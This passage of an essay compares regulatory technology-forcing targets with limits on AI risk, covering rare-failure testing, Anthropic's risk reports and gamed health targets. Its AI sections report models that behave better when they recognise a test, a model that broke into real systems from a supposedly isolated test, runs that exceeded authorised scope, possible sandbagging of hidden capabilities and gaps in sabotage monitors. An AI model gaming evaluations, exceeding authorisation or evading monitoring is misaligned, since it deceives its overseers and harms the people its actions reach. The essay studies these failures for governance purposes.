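The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave studied this episode in a 2005 paper, and Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a summary of their argument. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment, while Chrysler may have held back because it didn't believe the EPA would enforce the law. Its doubts were reasonable, because Congress had given the agency few options between a short delay and stopping a company from selling cars, and any government would have found it hard to close Chrysler.

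*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the Clean Air Act with a rule on airbags. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed that cars protect people in a crash without requiring them to fasten anything, and it soon set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats. Airbags became compulsory nearly 20 years later. The same companies faced both demands at the same time, and Gerard and Lave argue that airbags were no more complex or costly to adopt than catalytic converters. They attribute the difference to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules.

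Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, explain how this might have worked. Carmakers had more to gain by lobbying the road-safety agency, which could postpone its own deadlines, than the EPA, which needed an Act of Congress for any long delay. Lee and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because Gerard and Lave treat each technology as finished once carmakers introduced it. Airbags may have been much harder to get working well than emission controls. With only two cases to compare, it's hard to tell how much each factor mattered. Lee's earlier research on patents does suggest that the emission rules led to more invention.

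Making a target stricter can also make the threat of enforcement less credible. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a legal commentary, warns that when regulators demand too much, firms can count on "somebody stepping in" to release them from the obligation. If so, a company might work harder to meet a limit it considers barely possible than one it expects politicians to cancel.

Competition made it harder for carmakers to claim that the limits were impossible to meet. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, credits the converter to Johnson Matthey, which was new to supplying the car industry. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, now Mazda, were planning to sell cars with engines that met strict limits without a converter. A supplier with a device to sell, or a rival with a cleaner engine, gains from showing a regulator that a limit is achievable.

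### California's electric-car quotas

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board set a more ambitious target by requiring large carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which at the time meant battery-powered cars. Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) gives the quotas as 2 per cent of new cars from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003.

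The first quota never took effect because in March 1996, under heavy pressure from the industry, the board replaced all the quotas before 2003 with voluntary goals. It had come to doubt that people would buy expensive cars with a short range, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars*. In 1998 it let carmakers meet up to six percentage points of the remaining 10 per cent quota with very clean cars that still had some emissions. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) shows that by 2001 the requirement had shrunk to between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles, starting in 2003. Carmakers sued in 2002.

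A carmaker could add a catalytic converter to a car that people already wanted, and drivers would barely notice. Meeting California's quotas required it to design a different car and persuade people to buy it. Better engineering could help with both, but batteries improved more slowly than the board had expected.

People still disagree about whether the mandate failed. Hart calls it overreach and says it led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but little new vehicle development. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022) blames the industry's opposition and officials' lack of resolve. But Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) says the mandate may have prompted General Motors' electric EV1, which launched in December 1996, after the board had dropped the quota that would have required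 such cars.

The better argument for the mandate is that it probably helped electric cars spread once good batteries existed. The board weakened it repeatedly but never abolished it, and the revised rules let companies that sold more electric cars than required sell their surplus credits to others. Tesla earned money this way in its early years. But its cars used lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers had developed for portable electronics rather than to meet the mandate.

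### Two goals for cancer

Medical organisations have set targets too, usually without any penalty. In 1996 the American Cancer Society challenged the United States to halve its cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015, which required a fall of about 2.7 per cent a year. The rate fell by 26 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Pharmacy Times' *ACS Cancer Mortality Reduction Goal Falls Short* reports a fall of 32 per cent for men and 22 per cent for women.

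In *The American Cancer Society challenge goal to reduce US cancer mortality*, Byers, Wender and colleagues (2016) found the best progress in lung, colon, breast and prostate cancer, which doctors had ways to prevent, detect early or treat, according to The ASCO Post's *American Cancer Society Report Assesses Progress Against Goals Set for Nation*. Much of the progress came from measures already known in 1996. Michael Thun and Ahmedin Jemal of the American Cancer Society estimated that the decline in lung cancer, which they attributed to less smoking, made up about 40 per cent of the fall in men's cancer death rate between 1991 and 2003. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so much of that benefit came from people who had given up smoking, or never started, long before the Society set its goal.

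It is therefore hard to say whether the goal had any effect. The Society counted progress from 1990, when the death rate was near its peak, and the rate was already falling by 1996. There is also no similar country without a goal to compare against. Around the midpoint, researchers could see that the country would probably get only about halfway to the goal. CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* quotes their call to "better act on our current knowledge", especially by reducing smoking and obesity.

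Unlike the old goal, the Society's next one required a pace that one large group was already achieving. It aimed to cut the death rate by 40 per cent between 2015 and 2035, a figure that the American Cancer Society (2019) got by applying the trend among college graduates to everyone. The required pace, about 2.5 per cent a year, is almost as fast as in the old goal. The ASCO Post reports an estimate that known methods, healthier habits and more screening, could produce a fall of 33.5 per cent, which is most of the target.

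The US government's National Cancer Institute set a goal with no such method behind it. In February 2003 its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, told advisers that he aimed "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The institute was still working on its strategic plan, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). When advisers questioned him in June, he denied that the goal was unrealistic. That October the National Cancer Institute (2003) wrote "We will not fail!" at the end of a message on its budget.

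The institute hoped to reach its goal largely through new techniques for studying genes and proteins, according to the Wilson Center's *Confronting Cancer Now* (2003). In CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose*, the institute conceded that the goal "may appear impractical, if not irrational and impossible", but argued that cancer research was about to change radically. The goal did get attention, and *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach* describes a senator asking in 2005 what it would take to reach it five years sooner. But the institute's budget barely grew in the next few years.

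The strategic plan came out in 2006, three years after the goal, and von Eschenbach left that year to run the Food and Drug Administration. In 2015 nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer, more than in 2003, though only because the population had grown and aged. Researchers had made real advances in treatment by then, but they might well have made them without a deadline, and nobody at the institute faced a penalty for missing it.

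### The failures that few people cite

| Target | Knowledge at the start | Measure of progress | Who would pay for failure | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Experimental converters | Grams per mile in a standard test | Carmakers, though delays left the public with dirtier air | Postponed, with converters on most new cars |
| Airbags, 1969 | Early airbag designs | Crash tests with dummies | Carmakers | Postponed for nearly 20 years |
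| Zero-emission cars, 1990 | Expensive battery cars with a short range | Number of cars | Carmakers | Quotas withdrawn before the first one applied |
| Halving cancer deaths, 1996 | Less smoking, screening, some treatments | National death rate | Nobody at the Society | Missed, assessed in public and replaced |
| Ending death and suffering from cancer, 2003 | No known method | Deaths, with no clear measure of suffering | Nobody at the institute | Missed by a very wide margin |

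This is a small sample, and historians of regulation have their own favourite examples. One is the scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke. Taylor and colleagues (2005) found that regulation, and companies' anticipation of it, did more for the scrubber's invention than public research money. Industry had predicted bankruptcies, but scrubbers turned out to be fairly cheap. Another example is the replacement of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

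People remember such cases because they worked, as with companies' stretch goals. Far fewer know that the US road-safety agency, created in 1966 largely to force safer technology on carmakers, had mostly stopped making such rules by the mid-1980s. Mashaw and Harfst attribute this partly to heavy defeats in court. Many apparent successes also required little invention. *Radical Technology-Forcing*, a review of 1970s pollution laws, finds that companies met nearly all the first-round standards by adding existing equipment to the end of a pipe.

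Some experts define technology-forcing in a way that excludes the hardest cases. The National Research Council counts a standard as technology-forcing only if an experiment or pilot project has shown that it is feasible. A target for which no one has a working prototype, such as the National Cancer Institute's, wouldn't qualify. Gerard and Lave wrote in 2005 that "it is not possible to force invention" (quoted in Hudson, *Technology-forcing policies*).

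### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Hart reviewed research on environmental rules and listed twelve conditions that make firms more likely to respond by inventing something. No condition or combination of them guarantees success. A few of the conditions clearly hold for AI. The leading developers compete hard, have a lot of money and are used to inventing things, and a regulator could tell them what result to achieve without telling them how.

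Another of Hart's conditions is that at least some firms can see a promising way to comply. This holds for some AI risks. Anthropic's classifiers already block many jailbreaks, so a law that capped how often skilled testers could jailbreak a model could push every developer to improve on those classifiers, much as the exhaust limits pushed carmakers to improve the converter. For loss of control, developers have no early success comparable to the one test car in 500 that met the limits in 1972, so the problem is more like cancer in 2003 than car exhaust in 1970.

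The history of the scrubber suggests one way to narrow that gap. While the EPA was introducing the regulation, it helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing designs. A government that set a limit on some AI risk could likewise fund several rival approaches and publish the results, so that researchers outside the big companies could use them too. An independent firm with a safety method to sell could then play the part that Johnson Matthey did.

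The hazard carmakers faced also stayed the same, since carbon monoxide was no more poisonous in 1981 than in 1970. AI developers, by contrast, release more capable models every few months, and people who want to misuse them try new tricks when the old ones stop working, so a safeguard that is good enough this year may not be next year. Delays would also matter more, because if AI developers got the 11 years that carmakers took to meet the amended standards, they could release dozens of models in the meantime.

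The Clean Air Act covered every new car sold in the United States, including imports, so a manufacturer couldn't escape it by moving its factory abroad. AI developers face different rules in California, the European Union and China, and people anywhere can download some models. Hart found that companies often design products for the strictest large market, which suggests that a limit in the US or Europe could influence developers elsewhere. But a disaster caused by one unregulated model could affect everyone, whereas cleaner cars improved the air in Los Angeles whatever people drove in other countries.

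Enforcement would also be a problem. A limit that stopped all work on frontier models would threaten some of the world's most valuable companies, and they might expect politicians to relax it, as carmakers did. Developers bound by a state law can also ask Congress to override it. Developers might take a regulator more seriously if it could restrict a model to vetted customers, or limit what the model may do, before banning it outright. Ruckelshaus made a similar compromise when he introduced catalytic converters in California first.

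That compromise was safe because a failed converter did little harm. The car still ran, with dirtier exhaust, and engineers could measure the result, fix the fault and try again. AI developers can work this way on jailbreaks or on how often a model lies, but not on a catastrophe that has never happened.

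## Whether anyone can tell that a target has been met

Engineers could check whether a 1975 car met the exhaust limits by running it and measuring its emissions. A limit on a rare failure is harder to check, because nearly every test succeeds and someone has to decide how strongly a run of successes suggests that the limit has been met.

### What a clean record is worth

If a model has probability p of giving a dangerous answer each time someone asks for one, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts in a row without a dangerous answer is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see such a run can rule out any p that would have made it less than 5 per cent likely. The highest p they can't rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95 per cent upper bound the "rule of three".

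Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model meets a limit of 1 failure in 20, like the one xAI dropped, takes 59 attempts without a failure, because a model that fails 1 time in 20 has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.95^59) of passing them all. If one attempt fails, the tester needs 93 in total. A test of 59 attempts can also reject a model that is well within the limit, since one that fails only 1 time in 100 still has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once.

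| Limit | Clean attempts needed | Time at one attempt a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 570 years |

Confirming that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

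Two papers in 1993 worked out what this means for software that people's lives depend on. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if all you know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running for another t. Anyone who claims a billion failure-free hours for a program tested for a thousand must get nearly all their confidence from other evidence, such as the developers' methods or their record with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence could help only modestly. Even a mathematical proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may be wrong.

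Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A popular way around the problem was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agreed on. This relied on the versions failing independently, so that two would hardly ever fail together. In a 1980s experiment, however, students wrote 27 versions of one program, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough.

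Aircraft software has a good safety record, but nobody could have demonstrated the billion-hour figure by testing before the aircraft flew.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can easily copy a model. A thousand copies could make 300 million attempts in about seven months. For AI, running enough tests is therefore often less of an obstacle than ensuring that the tests measure the actual risk.

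### Hard to confirm and impossible to refute

It can be easy to show that a system has missed a target even when it is nearly impossible to confirm that it has met it. If a flight-control system meets the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, it has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in its first million, so a failure in that time would be strong evidence that it had missed the target.

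By contrast, survival would be very weak evidence that a limit on the yearly risk of extinction had been met. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, a million times Russell's looser limit, people would still have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next decade. No one would be left to record an extinction. A limit on the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack falls between these cases. An attack would be evidence of a high risk, but several years without one would be consistent with almost any low figure.

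Whether a target is testable can also change. If researchers found that a catastrophe had to begin with something they could observe, such as a model disabling its monitoring, they could at least collect evidence about that step.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's managers badly underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. In January 1986, the Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

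The higher figure was close to the actual failure rate of rockets. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail 1 time in 50 and that great care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They argued that with a crew aboard, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be, and they seem to have used a target as an estimate.

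The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only a risk above about 12 per cent per flight, so it was consistent with both the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The accident strongly favoured the engineers' estimate, under which a loss within 25 flights had a 22 per cent chance of happening, compared with 1 in 4,000 under the managers' estimate. NASA eventually flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two flights, or about 1 in 68.

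NASA had better evidence than the number of safe landings. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, although the designers had not expected any erosion. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, which has no safety margin because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

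NASA loosened its rules for the main engines in a similar way. At first, it would approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice that long without failing. After turbine blades cracked at 1,375 seconds, it made that the limit for blades, which removed the factor of two. The Federal Aviation Administration counted any crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman thought the cracks might be just a maintenance problem, but a target means little if people can redefine failure after they see the results.

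### Models that can recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a test is a fair sample of real use. This assumption is less safe for an AI model than for a rocket booster, because a model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those. It will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests, so it has a 55 per cent chance of passing 59 tests without a failure. If it did, the testers would conclude that its failure rate was below 5 per cent, when it was actually 10 per cent. If the model recognised every test, a million clean results would provide no more evidence about its behaviour in real tasks than 59 would.

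*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, describes an experiment at Anthropic that shows how this can happen. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase high scores by any means, then gave it impossible programming tasks, where it could score well only by cheating. It cheated much less when they described the task as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often showed it holding back because that was what the test required. Before this training, the model cheated about as often with or without that description. Because the researchers had made this model behave badly on purpose, the result doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary models.

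Testers also have to notice the failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, because a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked in a letter whether the company could affirm there were no others. There was a fourth, in records the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. If a search catches only half the failures, finding none is only as strong evidence as finding none in half as many trials with a search that catches every failure.

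High failure rates are much easier to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking challenge 43 times, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of those runs, affecting real people and organisations. That puts the rate between about 10 and 36 per cent in this setting, so even with so few runs, the model would clearly have exceeded a limit of 1 in 20.

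Another weakness of ability tests is that models outgrow them. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. That would have required harder tasks, so METR also relied on trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

### Whether a probability of extinction is worth anything

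Since nobody can measure the risk of extinction directly, people ask experts to estimate it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can justify a probability by counting similar past events, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has no close precedent and no accepted theory. Forecasters can rely only on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should restrict people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to those people.

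The estimates vary. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of forecasting on ordinary questions, gave 0.38 per cent. LeCun's and Amodei's estimates are much further apart, although they may not describe the same outcome.

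Estimates of AI risk also depend on how the question is worded. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, one group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, even though that outcome is narrower and so can't be more likely.

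Defenders of forecasting reply that a probability for a one-off event can still be tested as part of a forecaster's record. If someone has given a 20 per cent chance to a hundred different events and about 20 have happened, their next 20 per cent forecast deserves some weight. They also argue that a government that lets companies build a system is acting as if the risk is acceptable, even if it refuses to name a number.

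The first reply works well for probabilities like 20 per cent but poorly for very small ones. Forecasters usually score themselves by squared error. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gives it a one in a million chance gets practically none. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it would take an enormous number of questions to tell which of them is better at judging rare events.

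Shorter-term questions haven't settled it either. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, but the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how much they worried about extinction.

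If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restricting AI, then developers can't estimate it well enough to show that a model is within a limit. Unreliable estimates therefore weaken the case of whoever has the burden of proof. Russell would put that burden on developers, while most current laws put it on regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which a strict limit on extinction risk does not.

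### What "low" means in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic mostly describes the risk from its models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered its models of summer 2025, called the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The risk was still described as "very low" in February 2026. Axios reported that the company raised it to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

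The August argument rests on eight numbered claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It treats the risk as the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards.

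People can read very different numbers into "very unlikely". Suppose the misalignment, if it existed and nothing stopped it, would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time. If "very unlikely" means a 5 per cent chance that the misalignment exists, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 500. If it means 0.1 per cent, the chance is 1 in 25,000. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked them what odds they had had in mind, their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent.

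Words have an advantage, since a figure of 1 in 25,000 would suggest precision that Anthropic doesn't have. But a company can admit uncertainty and still give a numerical range for each word. As Mowshowitz complains, there is no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", so the conclusion is partly a matter of feel. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", while Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". They may disagree about the risk itself, or only about what the words mean.

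The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan or carry out harmful actions without leaving signs. The evidence comes largely from tests in which models do badly at hiding their reasoning and actions, but a model that was good at hiding them might do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations and accepts that several of the report's other claims would fail if the first one did.

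The safeguards may also be weaker than the company believes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were not running on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report came out during that period. In the August report's chapter on these weapons, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

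### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports. It wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had seen passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's review of the August chapter on misalignment had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, concludes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

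Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress, which the company treats as an early warning. In August, Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its research but had not doubled its pace. METR then got much greater access to the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

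A precise threshold didn't produce a clear answer, even for people with inside information. Measuring AI's effect requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other people can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

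Kasirzadeh (2024) had anticipated this problem in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. A measure is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if different assessors get consistent results. The warning threshold had a reliability problem. Kasirzadeh also wanted a way to hold developers responsible when they wrongly put a model in a safer class, which would give them a reason to look harder for mistakes.

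### Safety cases

When a risk can't be measured directly, other industries often require a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A regulator can challenge each step and the evidence for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI companies write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

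On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff should run the training, and how to investigate incidents of misalignment.

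This is candid, and OpenAI asks for the argument before training continues, when stopping is still easy. But a safety case needs a standard for "acceptably safe", and asking for a better argument doesn't set that standard.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's safeguards as layers, including isolated environments, alignment tests and monitoring. If four layers each stopped 90 per cent of dangerous actions independently, 1 in 10,000 would get through, but if whatever got past one layer got past them all, 1 in 10 would. Butler and Finelli's warning about software versions applies here, because somebody has to show that the layers fail independently.

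A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had looked for evidence to support a conclusion they already held, much as NASA's managers had.

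### Making a target testable

One remedy is to set targets for early signs, and the best of these are events that should never happen if the designers understand the system. After 24 flights, a target of losing fewer than 1 Shuttle in 100,000 flights was useless as a guide, but a rule that no seal should erode would have been visibly broken years before the accident. For AI, one such event might be a model reaching the internet from a test that its developers believe is isolated. A target of zero such events doesn't limit the chance of catastrophe to any known figure, but a single breach shows that the developers are wrong about something.

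Developers can also set limits on individual steps towards a disaster. To sabotage safety research, for example, a model would have to attempt it and evade the company's monitoring. Testers can't count real attempts that a model hides, but they can plant fake ones. If monitors caught about 3,000 planted attempts in a row, testers could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 in 1,000.

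Anthropic already tests its monitoring in roughly this way, and the results are mixed. A second filtering stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but Mowshowitz notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic knew about.

Anthropic's main reason for confidence is that a model would have to plan sabotage many times, so it would be caught at least once. If each of 50 traces had an independent 10 per cent chance of being noticed, the model would escape about 1 time in 200 (0.9^50). But if the monitor missed the first trace because it never checked that place, it would probably miss the other 49 too. Planted attempts therefore need to come from people trying to find such gaps, preferably outsiders.

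Engineers sometimes redesign a system so that no single part has to be more reliable than tests can show. The British nuclear plant Sizewell B has a computerised system for shutting down the reactor, and a second shutdown system that doesn't rely on software. The computerised system could then have a target of around one failure in 10,000 demands, which about 30,000 tests without a failure can support. AI developers might similarly use a simple safeguard, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave a building, to back up a model that monitors other models.

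Finally, a company can say beforehand what result would count as missing the target. Anthropic has done something like this for automated research. Its CoBench test measures how many past research problems a model can diagnose, and the company thinks a score of about 85 per cent would mean a model could replace its research staff. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, about 22 points below that level.

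The misalignment rating has no equivalent. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for tests that nobody has invented, but Anthropic could still name events that would change its rating. For example, it could promise to raise the rating from "low" to "medium" if monitors missed more than 1 in 1,000 planted attempts, or if any model disabled its own monitoring during internal use. It would need to define a missed attempt before the tests began, so that nobody could later decide that some misses didn't count, as NASA did with cracks in its turbine blades.

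## What happens to targets that are being missed

When parts of the Shuttle's engines stopped meeting NASA's rules, managers changed what counted as a failure. People who are missing a target can also alter the figures, keep a target they have no way of meeting, or assume that some future technology will make up the difference. Governments have done all of these since the 1990s. AI companies have had targets for less time, but their record already has something in common with each.

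### Eight minutes for an ambulance

In 2001 the British government began rating health service organisations in England from zero to three stars each year. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror".

One target was for ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996 but apparently had little effect at first, and in 1999–2000 some ambulance services still managed only 40 per cent. Performance jumped after the government attached consequences to the target by making it a key part of the 2002–03 ratings. By the end of that year, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

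Emergency departments improved as well. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings, so they are a useful comparison. In March 2003, according to the official figures, almost nobody waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year. In Scotland 10 per cent of waiting patients had, in Wales 16 per cent and in Northern Ireland 22 per cent.

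Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Normally, the number of responses falls gradually with each extra minute. In the suspicious records it jumped at eight minutes and then fell sharply, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded eight-and-a-half-minute responses as faster than they were. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 per cent.

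To meet a four-hour target for emergency care, some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Another target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 96 per cent of emergency patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. Patients misremembering probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

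The patients harmed most were those whose care no target covered. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Economists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the British government's attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people. Before the star ratings, a fast response time was a fairly good sign of a well-run ambulance service, because it required enough crews in the right places. Once managers' jobs depended on response times, they had a reason to improve them in ways that did nothing for patients, so response times became a worse sign of quality.

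The same could happen to a test of whether AI models lie. A developer could train a model on questions very similar to those in the test, and its score would improve more than its honesty elsewhere.

A target can also discourage people from doing better than it requires. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory manager would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. xAI's limit on lying had a simpler version of this weakness, because a model that lied 49 per cent of the time met it as fully as one that never lied.

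Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real, because the government never systematically audited the figures. The four-hour target probably saved lives even though hospitals gamed it. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in 2018 that it cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their death rate by 14 per cent, although it also led doctors to admit more people to hospital.

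English hospitals could shorten waits honestly by bringing in more staff or reorganising their work. But managers who don't know how to meet a target can reach it only by luck or by gaming the measurement.

### Every child proficient by 2014

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, every American pupil was supposed to be proficient in reading and maths by the 2013–14 school year. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and repeatedly missed their yearly targets faced growing penalties: at first they had to let pupils transfer to other schools, and they could eventually be required to replace their staff. But Congress left it to each state to write its own tests and decide what "proficient" meant.

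Nobody knew how to get every pupil to a demanding standard. In 2003 the testing expert Robert Linn calculated how long it would take if national test scores kept rising as they had in the 1990s. Pupils aged nine or ten would all be proficient in maths after 57 years, and those in their last year of school after 166. States set their own definitions of proficiency, most of them less strict than the national test's, so a state could get closer to 100 per cent by choosing an easier definition.

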